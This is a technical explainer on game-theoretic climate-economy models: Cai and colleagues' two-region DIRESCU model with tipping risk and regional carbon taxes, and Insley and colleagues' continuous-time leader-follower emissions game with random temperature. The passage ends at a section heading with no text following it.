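Cai and colleagues wrote the time-backward algorithm to solve the Dynamic Integration of Regional Economy and Spatial Climate under Uncertainty (DIRESCU) model. It divides the world at 30° north into the North and the Tropic-South, which covers three quarters of the planet's surface. Earlier models of non-cooperative climate policy had either an open-loop equilibrium or a feedback equilibrium with few variables and two regions that behave alike. DIRESCU has a feedback equilibrium between two unequal regions and a climate about as detailed as that of DICE.

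### Heat, ice and two economies

The ten continuous state variables are each region's capital, the carbon in the air, in the upper ocean and in the deep ocean, each region's air temperature, the ocean's temperature, the sea level, and the current damage from a tipping event. The eleventh state variable is a switch that records whether the tipping event has happened.

Greenhouse gases trap the same extra heat over both regions, but the North warms more because warmer tropical air carries more heat and moisture toward the pole. Climate scientists call this polar amplification. Let $T_{t,1}$ and $T_{t,2}$ be the warming since 1900 in the North and the Tropic-South, $T^O_t$ the warming of the ocean, and $F_t$ the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. With the paper's parameters, rounded, the temperatures follow

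$$T_{t+1,1}=T_{t,1}+0.053\,F_t+H_t-0.09\,(T_{t,1}-T^O_t),$$

$$T_{t+1,2}=T_{t,2}+0.053\,F_t-H_t-0.09\,(T_{t,2}-T^O_t),$$

$$H_t=0.56\,T_{t,2}-0.66\,(T_{t,1}-T_{t,2}).$$

Here $H_t$ is the change in northward heat transport since 1900. It increases as the Tropic-South warms and decreases as the North warms. When temperatures change slowly, these effects balance with the North warming about 1.8 times as much as the Tropic-South. The 2015 starting values, 1.36 °C for the North and 0.765 °C for the Tropic-South, are already close to that ratio.

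Sea level rises each year by $0.00073\,T_{t,1}^{1.4}+0.007\,T^O_t$ metres and never falls. Northern warming melts glaciers and the Greenland ice sheet, while ocean warming expands the water and threatens the West Antarctic ice sheet. Thawing Arctic soil adds carbon to the air, about 1.2 billion tonnes a year once the North is 3 °C warmer than in 1900.

Each region produces output from capital and labour. The North starts with \$146 trillion of capital and the Tropic-South with \$77 trillion, but productivity at first grows faster in the Tropic-South, at 1.8% a year against 1.3%. Output after damage is

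$$Y_{t,i}=(1-J_t)\cdot\frac{\mathcal Y_{t,i}}{1+R_{t,i}},\qquad R_{t,i}=D_{t,i}-P_{t,i}D_{t,i},$$

where $\mathcal Y_{t,i}$ is output without climate change, $J_t$ is the share lost to the tipping event, $D_{t,i}$ is the damage from heat and sea level, $P_{t,i}$ is the share of that damage that the region prevents by spending on protection such as sea walls, and $R_{t,i}$ is the damage that remains. Cai and colleagues fitted $D_{t,i}$ to the damage estimates in RICE. One metre of sea-level rise would cost an unprotected North 1.6% of its output and an unprotected Tropic-South 1.1%. At three metres the losses are 11.7% and 7.0%. Heat has the opposite pattern, since 2 °C of local warming costs the North 0.3% and the Tropic-South 0.9%.

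### The tipping event

The only random event in DIRESCU is a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Its probability in year $t$ depends on warming in the North alone:

$$p_t=1-\exp\big(-0.00063\,\max\{0,\;T_{t,1}-1\}\big).$$

If the North is 3 °C warmer than in 1900, the exponent is $-0.00063\times2=-0.00126$ and the annual probability is 0.126%, or about 1 in 800. At the 2015 temperature it is about 1 in 4,400. Once the collapse begins, the damage $J_t$ rises by 0.3% of output a year in both regions until it reaches 15% after 50 years. No later policy can stop this rise, and spending on protection doesn't reduce the damage.

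The hazard rate, the 50 years and the 15% come from *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, 2016), which based its probabilities on an existing survey of expert opinion. These numbers are therefore judgments about an event nobody has measured. That paper models five interacting tipping points, which together raise the social cost of carbon from \$15 to \$116 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and DIRESCU keeps only one of them.

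### Risk and time in the same welfare function

Most climate models use a single number to represent both how willing people are to let their consumption vary from year to year and how averse they are to risk. Economists measure the first by the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, $\psi$, and the second by $\gamma$. In ordinary utility functions, $\gamma$ always equals $1/\psi$, so DICE-2016, which has $\psi=0.69$, has $\gamma=1.45$.

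Because of this link, raising $\gamma$ to 10 to represent cautious governments would force $\psi$ down to 0.1. People with such a low elasticity care very little about losses a century from now if they expect their descendants to be much richer. A change meant to make governments more careful about climate risk could therefore lower the carbon tax.

Recursive utility, which Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin introduced in 1989, lets the modeller choose the two numbers separately. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015), the paper that presents DSICE, adopts it because it fits the evidence on both attitudes better. Ordinary utility also fails to explain how much people pay to avoid risk, as Cai notes. Region $i$'s Bellman equation in DIRESCU is

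$$V_{t,i}(x_t)=\max_{c_{t,i},\,P_{t,i},\,\mu_{t,i}}\Big\{u(c_{t,i})L_{t,i}+\beta\,G_{t,i}\Big\},\qquad i=1,2,$$

$$G_{t,i}=\Big[\mathbb E_t\big(V_{t+1,i}(x_{t+1})^{\Theta}\big)\Big]^{1/\Theta},\qquad \Theta=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-1/\psi}.$$

- $c_{t,i}$ is consumption per person, $L_{t,i}$ the population and $\mu_{t,i}$ the share of industrial emissions that the region eliminates.
- $u(c)=c^{1-1/\psi}/(1-1/\psi)$ is the welfare of one person in one year.
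- $G_{t,i}$ is the certainty equivalent of next year's value, meaning the certain value that the region would accept in place of the risky one.

This form of $G_{t,i}$ applies when $\psi$ is above 1, which makes all values positive. When $\psi$ is below 1, the values are negative, and the same formula applies to their absolute values with a minus sign in front. If $\gamma=1/\psi$, $\Theta=1$ and $G_{t,i}$ becomes the expected value from the earlier Bellman equations. The planner's equation has the same form, but it adds the welfare of both regions together and uses a single value function.

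Cai and colleagues use $\psi=1.5$ and $\gamma=3.066$, from Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang's 2013 work on catastrophes, which gives $\Theta=-6.2$. Suppose next year's value is 100 with probability 0.9 and 80 with probability 0.1, so the expected value is 98. The certainty equivalent is 95.9 with $\Theta=-6.2$ and 87.1 with $\gamma=10$, where $\Theta=-27$. Raising $\gamma$ makes a region weight the bad outcome more heavily without changing its willingness to wait for consumption.

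### What each region decides

Each region makes three choices a year, and each has its own first-order condition. It saves until a dollar of capital next year is worth as much as a dollar of consumption now. The condition for abatement is

$$\frac{\theta_{t,i}\,\theta_2\,\mu_{t,i}^{\theta_2-1}\,Y_{t,i}}{\sigma_{t,i}\,\mathcal Y_{t,i}}=-\frac{\partial G_{t,i}/\partial M_{t+1}}{\partial G_{t,i}/\partial K_{t+1,i}},$$

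where $\sigma_{t,i}$ is emissions per unit of output, $\theta_{t,i}$ is the share of output it would cost to eliminate all emissions, and $\theta_2=2.6$. The left side is the cost of eliminating one more tonne. The right side is the regional social cost of carbon, computed from the certainty equivalent of next year's value.

With the paper's parameters, the left side in 2015 is about $1{,}710\,\mu^{1.6}$ dollars per tonne of carbon for the North and $2{,}190\,\mu^{1.6}$ for the Tropic-South. These curves give the emission cuts each region would make under a carbon tax. At \$185 a tonne, for instance, the North eliminates about a quarter of its industrial emissions.

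Protection affects only this year's output, so each region chooses $P_{t,i}$ to maximize output net of all costs. The condition for this choice contains no value function and is the same for the planner. Preventing a share $P$ of the damage costs $0.115\,P^{3.6}$ of output, so preventing the first part of the damage is cheap and preventing the last part is very expensive. With damage of 2% of output, a region prevents about 31% of it and spends 0.17% of output to do so. Cooperation affects protection only indirectly. When the regions don't cooperate, they emit more, which increases the damage, and both spend more on protection.

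### Why no capital crosses the border

The planner in DIRESCU can move resources between the regions at a cost that rises with the square of the gap between what a region spends and what it produces. Cai and colleagues scale this cost to roughly 0.5% of output. Without cooperation, there are no transfers.

To see why, let region 1 send an amount $\Delta\ge0$ to region 2. Its budget becomes

$$I_{t,1}+c_{t,1}L_{t,1}+\Delta+\text{border cost}=\widehat Y_{t,1},$$

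where $I_{t,1}$ is investment and $\widehat Y_{t,1}$ is output net of damage, abatement and protection. Every dollar sent reduces region 1's own consumption or investment by at least a dollar. Region 2 has made no promise in return, so the derivative of region 1's welfare with respect to $\Delta$ is negative at every level, and the best choice is the lowest permitted one, zero. The same argument applies to region 2. (The paper prints the transfer terms in the two budgets with their signs reversed, which looks like a slip and doesn't alter the conclusion.)

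The proof leaves out the effect of a gift on region 2's capital, which is part of the state and so affects region 2's later emissions and region 1's future. This effect would most likely hurt the giver a second time, because more capital means more output, and emissions in this model are proportional to output. Loans are impossible because no state variable records a debt, and a feedback strategy can depend only on the state. Region 1 also cannot make a payment conditional on region 2 cutting emissions, because the model has no contracts.

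### Carbon taxes with and without cooperation

The table gives the optimal carbon taxes for 2015 in dollars per tonne of carbon, with the tax per tonne of carbon dioxide in brackets. The bracketed figures are 12/44 of the others because a tonne of carbon makes 44/12 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| | North | Tropic-South |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, with tipping risk | \$454 (\$124) | \$318 (\$87) |
| Feedback equilibrium, with tipping risk | \$185 (\$50) | \$152 (\$41) |
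| Planner, no tipping risk | \$198 (\$54) | \$137 (\$37) |
| Feedback equilibrium, no tipping risk | \$90 (\$25) | \$67 (\$18) |

In the feedback equilibrium, the taxes are less than half the planner's. Given the abatement cost curves above, the planner eliminates about 44% of industrial emissions in the North and 30% in the Tropic-South in the first year, while the selfish regions eliminate about 25% and 19%.

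Kotchen's static model predicts that the planner's price equals the sum of the prices that selfish countries would choose. DIRESCU comes close to this, though its planner has two prices because moving capital is costly. With tipping risk, the two feedback taxes add up to \$337, between the planner's \$318 and \$454. Without the risk, they add up to \$157, between \$137 and \$198.

Part of the drop from the planner's taxes to the feedback taxes occurs because transfers end, not because each region disregards the climate damage it causes the other. Cai and colleagues also solved a planner's problem in which no capital can cross the border, and the taxes were \$540 in the North and \$275 in the Tropic-South. Against this benchmark, non-cooperation reduces the northern tax by two thirds and the southern tax by 45%. Transfers lower the North's tax because they leave it with less capital and therefore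 less output to lose, and they raise the Tropic-South's tax because they give it more of both.

The paper reports no open-loop equilibrium for DIRESCU. In the two-period game, we could split the gap between the planner and the feedback equilibrium into the part caused by selfish planning alone and the part caused by each region expecting the other to react, but we can't do that here. Without tipping risk, we could still make this comparison by applying iterated best response to the published equations, which would give the open-loop taxes with little computation.

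The risk of a single tipping event roughly doubles the taxes, whether or not the regions cooperate. In the feedback equilibrium, it adds \$95 to the northern tax and \$85 to the southern one. Under the social planner, it adds \$256 in the north and \$181 in the south. The increases are smaller without cooperation because preventing the event is a public good, and each region considers only its own benefit from it.

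### The chance of tipping, and what happens afterwards

The event occurs before 2100 in 9.6% of simulated futures under the planner and 10.7% in the feedback equilibrium. With 10,000 simulations, each percentage has a sampling error of about 0.3 points. Under the planner, the cumulative probability of the event reaches 1% in 2035, 2% in 2047 and 5% in 2072.

The probability of tipping by 2100 differs by only 1.1 percentage points between the planner and the feedback equilibrium, although taxes differ by a factor of two or more. Nothing in the model is random before the event, so this probability depends only on how many degree-years the North spends above 1 °C. The two probabilities imply that northern warming is similar in both cases, averaging about 2.9 °C over the 85 years under the planner and 3.1 °C in the feedback equilibrium. If the North had stayed at its 2015 temperature, the probability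 would have been 1.9%. Most of the risk this century therefore comes from warming that even the planner considers too expensive to prevent.

As in DSICE, the carbon tax falls sharply as soon as the event happens. For simplicity, assume that before the event a region values its future at the expected value $(1-p)V^0+pV^1$, where $p$ is the probability that the collapse begins, $V^0$ is the region's future value if it has not begun, and $V^1$ is the value if it has. An extra tonne of emissions lowers both $V^0$ and $V^1$ through ordinary damage. It also raises $p$, which lowers the expected value by the rise in $p$ multiplied by $V^0-V^1$. The tax before the event reflects both losses. Afterwards, emissions can no longer affect whether the collapse begins, so the tax reflects only ordinary damage.

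After tipping, the regions relax their policies and atmospheric carbon grows faster. In the simulations without tipping, the stricter policy continues. On average, the tipping risk lowers atmospheric carbon in 2100 by 200 billion tonnes under the planner and by 100 billion tonnes in the feedback equilibrium. The atmosphere held 851 billion tonnes of carbon in 2015.

Without cooperation, both regions are warmer in 2100, but the range of simulated temperatures is narrower because the regions do less to prevent the tipping event and so have less prevention policy to abandon when it occurs.

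### Which assumptions move the taxes

Cai and colleagues solved the model again with parts removed and with different preferences. The table shows the initial taxes with tipping risk, in dollars per tonne of carbon, listing the North first.

| Version | Planner | Feedback equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 454 / 318 | 185 / 152 |
| No damage from sea-level rise | 294 / 207 | 116 / 109 |
| No spending on protection | 855 / 601 | 400 / 299 |
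| Risk aversion of 10 instead of 3.066 | 519 / 363 | 208 / 174 |
| Elasticity of 0.69 instead of 1.5 | 114 / 69 | 55 / 32 |
| Elasticity of 0.69 and risk aversion of 10 | 132 / 80 | 63 / 38 |

The feedback taxes are well below the planner's in every row, but tax levels depend more on the elasticity of substitution than on whether the regions cooperate. The planner would charge the North \$114 if the elasticity were 0.69, which is less than the \$185 a selfish North would charge itself if it were 1.5.

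The elasticity matters so much because it determines how heavily a growing economy discounts the future. Economists approximate the discount rate on consumption as the rate of pure impatience, here 1.5% a year, plus the growth rate of consumption divided by $\psi$. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4.4% with an elasticity of 0.69 and 2.8% with an elasticity of 1.5. A dollar of damage a century from now then counts as 1.2 cents today with the lower elasticity and 5.8 cents with the higher one. That is about a fivefold difference, close to the fourfold difference between the taxes. Discounting also explains why the southern tax falls more than the northern one when the elasticity drops, since the Tropic-South grows faster.

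Raising risk aversion from 3.066 to 10 raises the taxes by 12% to 19%. The effect is small because the collapse lowers each region's value by only a modest share. With an elasticity of 1.5, welfare rises with the cube root of consumption, so a permanent 15% loss of consumption lowers welfare by only about 5%, and by less while the damage is still building up. Higher risk aversion can also have the opposite effect. Cai reports that it lowers the social cost of carbon in DSICE with random economic growth and no tipping risk when the elasticity is large.

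Leaving out protection roughly doubles the feedback taxes and raises the planner's by 88%, because emissions do more harm when regions cannot protect themselves from the damage. The effect is even larger without tipping risk, where the North's feedback tax rises from \$90 to \$355. Protection prevents a larger share of damage when the damage is high, so this result depends on severe sea-level damage far in the future, where the model is least reliable.

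Heat transport has a smaller effect. If no extra heat moves north, the North warms less, the model underestimates the chance of tipping, and the planner's initial taxes are about 13% lower in both regions. Without tipping risk, removing heat transport hardly changes the planner's taxes. In the feedback equilibrium it lowers the North's tax and slightly raises the Tropic-South's, because the North then faces less warming of its own and the Tropic-South faces more. Leaving out the carbon from thawing soil makes little difference.

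### How far to trust the numbers

The border between the two regions, the 30th parallel, runs through the United States, Egypt, India and China, so neither region is a government or an alliance. Where it cuts a RICE region, Cai and colleagues divide the population roughly by land area. Merging countries into one region assumes that they already cooperate, which raises the taxes, and it hides how unevenly the harm falls. The *Walras–Bowley Lecture* (2026), which presents a climate and economy model with very high geographic resolution, finds very large differences in damage from place to place.

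DIRESCU's headline results are the taxes that the regions should have charged in 2015, the model's first year. Actual emissions since then have not followed either solution. Calculating taxes for today's governments would require a later starting state and adjusted technology trends. For instance, the cost of eliminating the last tonne of emissions falls by 0.5% a year in DIRESCU, half the rate that the latest DICE uses until 2050.

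The climate equations have known weaknesses. The carbon cycle is linear, so oceans absorb the same share of a large pulse as of a small one. Cai and colleagues fitted it to standard emission scenarios, and it matches all of them well except the one with the highest emissions. They argue that this matters little because optimal policy keeps the world away from that path. They took the three-layer structure from DICE-2016. According to Cai's review, a recalibration against detailed climate models later found errors in the DICE-2016 climate module, and the 2023 version of DICE replaced that module. The tipping damage is also the same share of output in both regions, although a collapse of Atlantic currents is unlikely to affect them equally.

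The damage estimates are the most serious limitation. According to the text, the Tropic-South loses 9% of its output to heat when it is 4.7 °C warmer, but the parameters in the appendix give about 3%, so one of the two must be wrong. Both figures are low compared with the statistical studies that Cai and colleagues cite. In one of them, Burke and colleagues (2015) project that warming on a high-emission path would reduce output in 2100 by 75% in the poorest 40% of countries. Cai and colleagues accept that they may have underestimated damage in the Tropic-South and overestimated it in the North.

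The paper is also still a working paper. It appeared in 2018 as *Climate Policy under Cooperation and Competition between Regions with Spatial Heat Transport* and under its present title in September 2019. Cai's review of November 2025 still lists the 2019 version. The 2018 abstract already claimed that feedback taxes are much lower than the planner's and that the North's are higher than the Tropic-South's, so the revision kept the main findings.

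### Which region has the higher price

When the regions in DIRESCU do not cooperate, the North sets a higher carbon tax than the Tropic-South, \$50 per tonne of carbon dioxide compared with \$41. The order is reversed in Cai, Brock and Xepapadeas's model of damage to growth, which uses the same border between regions and has a carbon cost of \$49 in the North and \$137 in the Tropics. The northern figures are almost identical, so the reversal seems to come entirely from the Tropics.

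The match between the northern figures is a coincidence. The growth model has no tipping event, and its preferences correspond to an elasticity of 0.69. Under the same conditions, DIRESCU's feedback taxes are \$29 per tonne of carbon in the North and \$17 in the Tropic-South, or about \$8 and \$5 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The growth model's price is then about six times as high in the North and about thirty times as high in the Tropics. The much larger tropical gap comes mainly from the damage assumptions, although the models also differ in their climate equations, in whether regions can protect themselves and in the type of equilibrium. In the growth model, a year at 1 °C above the 2015 temperature reduces tropical output by 12.1%, ten times the northern loss. In DIRESCU, the same warming causes heat damage of less than 2% of output in the Tropic-South, whichever of the paper's two damage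 figures is right.

When damage is this mild, the size of the economy matters more. A selfish region's price equals the dollar value of its own losses, and both the tipping event and sea-level rise reduce output by a percentage. The same percentage loss costs more dollars in the North, whose economy is initially larger. Sea-level rise also causes a larger percentage loss there.

Without sea-level damage or tipping risk, the feedback taxes are almost equal, at \$32 in the North and \$33 in the Tropic-South, the only case in the paper where the Tropic-South's is higher. Adding sea-level damage alone raises them to \$90 and \$67, adding tipping risk alone raises them to \$116 and \$109, and adding both raises them to \$185 and \$152. Most of the gap between the two taxes therefore comes from sea-level damage, and the rest comes from tipping risk.

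In the growth model too, the selfish North's carbon cost rises above the Tropics' under the projection in which warming severely harms northern growth. The order of the regional prices therefore depends on the damage estimates, and neither paper can show which region would choose the higher tax in reality. A poor region can lose a larger share of its income than a rich one and still have a lower price per tonne, because the price measures the loss in dollars.

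## Two emitters and a randomly moving temperature in continuous time

In DIRESCU, temperature follows a predictable path until the tipping event, although measured global temperature fluctuates from year to year. Insley, Snoddon and Forsyth (2020), in *Strategic interactions and uncertainty in decisions to curb greenhouse gas emissions*, model temperature as moving randomly all the time. Their model has two large emitters, one stock of carbon, one temperature and no capital. It is small enough to solve many times, so they can vary the damages, the size of the random movements and the order in which the regions decide.

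### A temperature that wanders around a target

Let $S$ be the carbon in the air, in billions of tonnes (Gt), and $X$ the global warming since pre-industrial times. Temperature follows

$$dX=\eta\,\big[\bar X(S,t)-X\big]\,dt+\sigma\,dZ.$$

- $\bar X(S,t)$ is the temperature toward which the climate drifts, given the carbon in the air. Each doubling of the stock raises it by about 2.9 °C.
- $\eta$ is the speed of the drift, about 0.025 a year at the start, so the gap between $X$ and its target halves in about 27 years.
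- $dZ$ is a random step. Over a year these steps add up to a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1.
- $\sigma$ is the volatility, which scales the random steps.

This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which economists usually call mean-reverting. Insley and colleagues estimate $\sigma=0.1$ from temperature records since 1880. At today's carbon stock the target is 1.9 °C, about 0.9 °C above the starting temperature. The drift therefore adds about 0.02 °C in the first year, while the random movement has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. Over decades the drift has the larger effect, because the random steps partly cancel out. In the long run the temperature varies around its target with a standard deviation of 0.44 °C.

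Carbon has no random term of its own. The stock rises with the two regions' emissions and falls as oceans and forests absorb part of the excess over the pre-industrial 588 Gt:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=E_1+E_2-\rho(t)\,(S-588).$$

The removal rate $\rho$ starts at 1% a year and declines. Region $p$ can emit up to 10 Gt of carbon a year and receives, per year,

$$\pi_p=10E_p-\tfrac12E_p^2-0.75\,e^{X}.$$

Income comes only from emissions, and damage rises exponentially with temperature. At 3 °C, damage equals 30% of the largest income a region can earn, and above about 4.2 °C it exceeds that income. Insley and colleagues subtract damage from income, whereas DICE multiplies output by a damage factor. Under the DICE approach, a region that stopped emitting would have no income, so its climate losses would immediately fall to zero.

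### From the Bellman equation to the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation

The Bellman equation compares today with the next period. To obtain its continuous-time form, we make the period a short interval $h$:

$$V_p(X,S,t)=\pi_p\,h+e^{-rh}\,\mathbb E\big[V_p(X_{t+h},S_{t+h},t+h)\big],$$

where $r$ is the discount rate, here 1% a year. Over the interval, the stock and the temperature drift a little, and each drift changes the value by its size times the slope of $V_p$. The random step moves the temperature up or down by about $\sigma\sqrt h$ with equal chance. The slope's effect cancels on average, but the curvature's does not, and it changes the expected value by $\tfrac12\sigma^2h\,\partial^2V_p/\partial X^2$. If welfare falls ever faster as the world warms, this term is negative, since a hot surprise costs more than an equally large cool one brings.

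Subtracting $V_p$ from both sides, dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ shrink to zero gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

$$rV_p=\frac{\partial V_p}{\partial t}+\max_{E_p}\Big\{\pi_p+\big[E_1+E_2-\rho\,(S-588)\big]\frac{\partial V_p}{\partial S}\Big\}+\eta\,(\bar X-X)\frac{\partial V_p}{\partial X}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2V_p}{\partial X^2}.$$

The left side is the yearly return required on an asset worth $V_p$. The right side is this year's payoff plus the expected change in value. The best interior choice satisfies $10-E_p=-\partial V_p/\partial S$, where $-\partial V_p/\partial S$ is the regional social cost of carbon in units of welfare.

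There is one such equation per region, and as in discrete time they have to be solved together.

### Solving backward between decision dates

Governments do not revise climate policy every instant, so Insley and colleagues let the regions choose emissions only once every two years, from eleven levels in whole numbers from 0 to 10 Gt a year. Emissions are fixed between decision dates, so the equation no longer contains a maximum. The solution has five steps.

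1. Assign a value to every state in year 150. Insley and colleagues assume that the world has decarbonised by then, so both regions earn the maximum income forever while still suffering from the warming they have caused.
2. Go back two years with emissions fixed, once for each of the 121 pairs of emission levels. The carbon stock moves predictably, so the computer can trace where it will be. For example, 800 Gt with total emissions of 14 Gt becomes about 812 Gt a year later. The computer reads the value at that stock by drawing a straight line between the nearest grid points. An equation in temperature alone remains, which it solves by replacing derivatives with differences between neighbouring grid points.
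3. At the decision date, find the regions' choices at every grid point by trying all 121 pairs.
4. Repeat until year 0, over about 75 decision dates.
5. Run the model forward 10,000 times with random temperature steps, looking up the regions' choices as each simulated future unfolds. This Monte Carlo simulation gives the spread of possible temperatures, emissions and welfare.

The grid has 27 temperatures and 21 carbon stocks. With the 121 emission pairs, that makes about 69,000 values per region at each date, compared with 19.5 million nodes for DIRESCU. The stock grid is coarse. Its 21 points run from 588 to 10,000 Gt, so the average gap is about 470 Gt, more than thirty years of emissions at 14 Gt a year. Insley and colleagues doubled the number of points in each direction and judged the results accurate enough, but they don't say how much the results changed.

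### A leader, a follower and missing equilibria

Step 3 needs a rule for the game at each date. Insley and colleagues use a Stackelberg game, in which one region, the leader, chooses first and the other, the follower, observes that choice and replies. For each emission level the leader might choose, the computer finds the follower's best reply. The leader then picks the level that gives it the best outcome after the follower's reply. Both regions still follow feedback rules, because they choose again at every date and state.

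They chose this game because it always has a solution, whereas a Nash equilibrium may not exist. Known results for continuous-time games guarantee a well-behaved system of equations when random shocks directly affect every state variable. Here the shocks directly affect the temperature but not the carbon stock.

An equilibrium can be missing at a single state. Suppose region 1 wants to cut emissions only if region 2 also cuts, because only a joint effort would avert disaster. Region 2 wants to cut only if region 1 does not, because otherwise it can rely on region 1's effort. If both cut, region 2 wants to emit more. If only region 1 cuts, it wants to stop. If neither cuts, region 2 wants to cut, and if only region 2 cuts, region 1 wants to cut too. One region always wants to change its choice, so there is no equilibrium. If region 1 is the leader, an equilibrium exists, because region 1 knows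 that region 2 will do the opposite and chooses the better of the two outcomes.

Insley and colleagues checked for a Nash equilibrium at every grid point and date, and found one in only about 25% of cases. Only 8% to 9% of their leader-follower solutions are also Nash equilibria, because the leader could usually gain by changing its emissions if the follower's stayed fixed. Their rules are therefore mostly not a feedback Nash equilibrium.

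The percentages depend on which emission levels the regions can choose. In Insley, Snoddon and Forsyth's 2018 working paper of the same title, which allows only four levels (0, 3, 7 and 10 Gt), equilibria exist at about 65% of the grid points, and 25% of the leader-follower solutions are Nash. A finer set of levels gives each region more ways to deviate, although many of the extra deviations may gain very little. The versions also differ in their terminal values, so the choice of levels may not explain the whole change. Neither version reports how much a region could gain by deviating, which would show whether the missing equilibria matter in practice.

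The check also covers only equilibria in which each emitter chooses a definite emission level. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many choices has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Given the value functions for the next date, an equilibrium in random emission levels therefore exists even at the states where the check finds none. A government that chose its emission target at random would be an odd model of policy, though.

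### Who moves, and when

*Climate Games* (Insley and Forsyth, 2019) uses the four-level version of the model to compare three other ways of playing. In the leader-leader game, which Insley and Forsyth also call "Trumpian", each region wrongly believes that it leads and the other will adapt. In the interleaved game, the regions take turns, deciding two years apart, so each keeps its emissions fixed for four years. In the third variant, the regions play a Nash equilibrium wherever one exists, choosing the one with the lowest total emissions if there are several, and play the leader-follower game elsewhere.

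| Game | Total welfare compared with leader-follower | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Leader-leader | about 5% lower | The former leader loses about 10%; the former follower gains 1.5% |
| Interleaved, two years apart | about 2% higher | The follower gains; the leader gains only if the follower starts with low emissions |
| Interleaved, four years apart | lower | Waiting eight years between decisions is too long |
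| Nash where it exists | 0.5% to 2% higher | The follower gains; the leader does no better |

These figures are for a carbon stock of 800 Gt and temperatures near today's, except that the range in the last row covers temperatures from 0 to 3 °C. At 1,400 Gt the differences are larger. Playing Nash where possible raises total welfare by 5% to 12%, and the leader benefits too.

The interleaved results fit the trade-off in the two-period carbon game, where the ability to react raised emissions but also let regions respond to shocks. When one region must wait some years to reply, the other cannot count on it to cut emissions at once and so has more reason to restrain its own. With longer gaps, though, the regions respond too slowly to changes in temperature and carbon. Insley and Forsyth also prove that the interleaved game becomes the leader-follower game as the gap between decisions shrinks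 to zero.

All these differences are small next to the gain from cooperation, which is more than 50% in the version with eleven emission levels.

### Identical regions against the planner

The simulations start at 1 °C of warming and 800 Gt of carbon. At low carbon stocks, each region initially emits 7 Gt a year. The regions stop emitting only when the stock reaches about 2,700 Gt, whereas the planner stops at 1,800 Gt.

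| | Leader-follower game | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Median warming after 50 years | 2.50 °C | 2.12 °C |
| Median warming after 100 years | 3.67 °C | 2.96 °C |
| 95th percentile after 100 years | 4.36 °C | 3.62 °C |
| Total expected welfare | 2,068 | 3,206 |
| Total expected welfare with $\sigma=0.3$ | 558 | 2,081 |

After a century, the median temperature in the game is as high as in an unusually hot outcome under the planner. The leader emits more than the follower and is slightly better off, but both would do much better under the planner.

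The gap depends heavily on the exponential damage function. With damage proportional to the square of temperature, the planner and the regions in the game all emit about 9 Gt per region, close to the maximum, so cooperation hardly matters. With cubic damage, emissions are somewhat lower but never reach zero. Insley and colleagues prefer the exponential form because it makes warming above 3 °C disastrous. They note that economists generally fit damage functions to estimates for warming between 0 and 3 °C, so there is little evidence about damage at the higher temperatures on which their results depend.

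### Why volatility matters here

In the two-period game, random shocks to the stock left the emission rules unchanged because damage was quadratic. Exponential damage breaks that property. If temperature is normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $v$, expected damage is proportional to

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{X}\big]=e^{m+v/2}.$$

Emissions affect the mean temperature, and the variance $v$ multiplies expected damage. In the long run $v=\sigma^2/2\eta$, which is about 0.2 in the base case of $\sigma=0.1$ and 1.8 for $\sigma=0.3$. Volatility raises expected damage by 10% in the first case and by about 140% in the second. For any fixed emission path, tripling the volatility is therefore like making climate damage about 2.2 times as large at every temperature.

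When Insley and colleagues triple the volatility, both the planner and the regions in the game emit less. This lowers median warming, but in the worst 5% of futures warming exceeds 4.5 °C even under the planner. Welfare drops by 35% under the planner and by 73% in the game.

Insley and colleagues report that the planner's welfare is 1.6 times the game's in the base case and 3.7 times with high volatility. These ratios exaggerate the change because they depend on where the welfare scale has its zero, and the game's total is close to it. The difference between planner and game grows by about a third, from 1,138 to 1,523. The 2018 version gives a similar increase, 35% to 45%, so the conclusion that volatility makes cooperation more valuable holds under both menus of emission levels. Whether the planner or the game cuts emissions more depends on the menu. The planner reacts more strongly with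 four emission levels, but the relative cut is larger in the game with eleven.

The higher volatility is hypothetical, three times the value estimated from the records. Even without emissions, temperature would then stray from its target with a long-run standard deviation of 1.3 °C, and variation that large has not occurred since 1880.

### Unequal damages and unequal preferences

To study unequal harm, Insley and colleagues raise the exponent in the follower's damage from $X$ to $1.15X$, which makes its losses 57% larger than the leader's at 3 °C. The follower then cuts its emissions sharply. When the carbon stock is below about 1,700 Gt, the leader emits more than it would next to an identical region, because the follower is doing the cutting. Above 1,700 Gt the leader emits less, because it can expect the follower not to offset its cuts by emitting more, and a joint effort can still limit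 the damage. The median stock stays below 1,200 Gt, so in most futures the leader takes advantage of the follower's cuts to emit more. Total emissions are still lower than with equal damages.

At the start, the leader expects to be better off in this game than under the planner, so it would refuse to cooperate without compensation, as some countries in Kotchen's model would. The planner also lets the harmed region emit more. Insley and colleagues interpret this as making up for its greater losses, but judging by the payoffs, the reason seems narrower. Both regions earn the same income from the same emissions, and each extra tonne is worth less than the last, so an equal split of any emissions total gives the highest combined income. When the best total is an odd number of gigatonnes, it can't be split equally in whole units, and the two nearly equal splits tie. The planner breaks the tie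 in favour of more equal welfare, so it gives the extra gigatonne to the region that suffers more.

Regions may also differ in how much their citizens care about emissions as such, as with California and British Columbia, which priced carbon early. Insley and colleagues give the leader 3 extra units of welfare for every gigatonne it stays below 10, which lowers its value of an extra tonne from $10-E$ to $7-E$. At low carbon stocks the follower responds by emitting more, an example of the green paradox. From about 1,400 Gt upward it emits the same or less, which they call a green bandwagon. The follower can then count on the leader's restraint, so its own cuts can still prevent the worst damage. Along the median path the follower emits more in total, but the carbon stock is lower than without the green preference.

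These effects depend on the menu of emission levels. In the 2018 version, the follower's extra emissions occurred at stocks between 1,700 and 1,900 Gt, and for part of that range the leader's green preference raised world emissions. In the later version, which has eleven levels, the extra emissions occur at low stocks, and total emissions fall at most stocks. Menus in steps of 1 Gt and 0.5 Gt give similar results, so the later version is more reliable.

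### What a small model gains and loses

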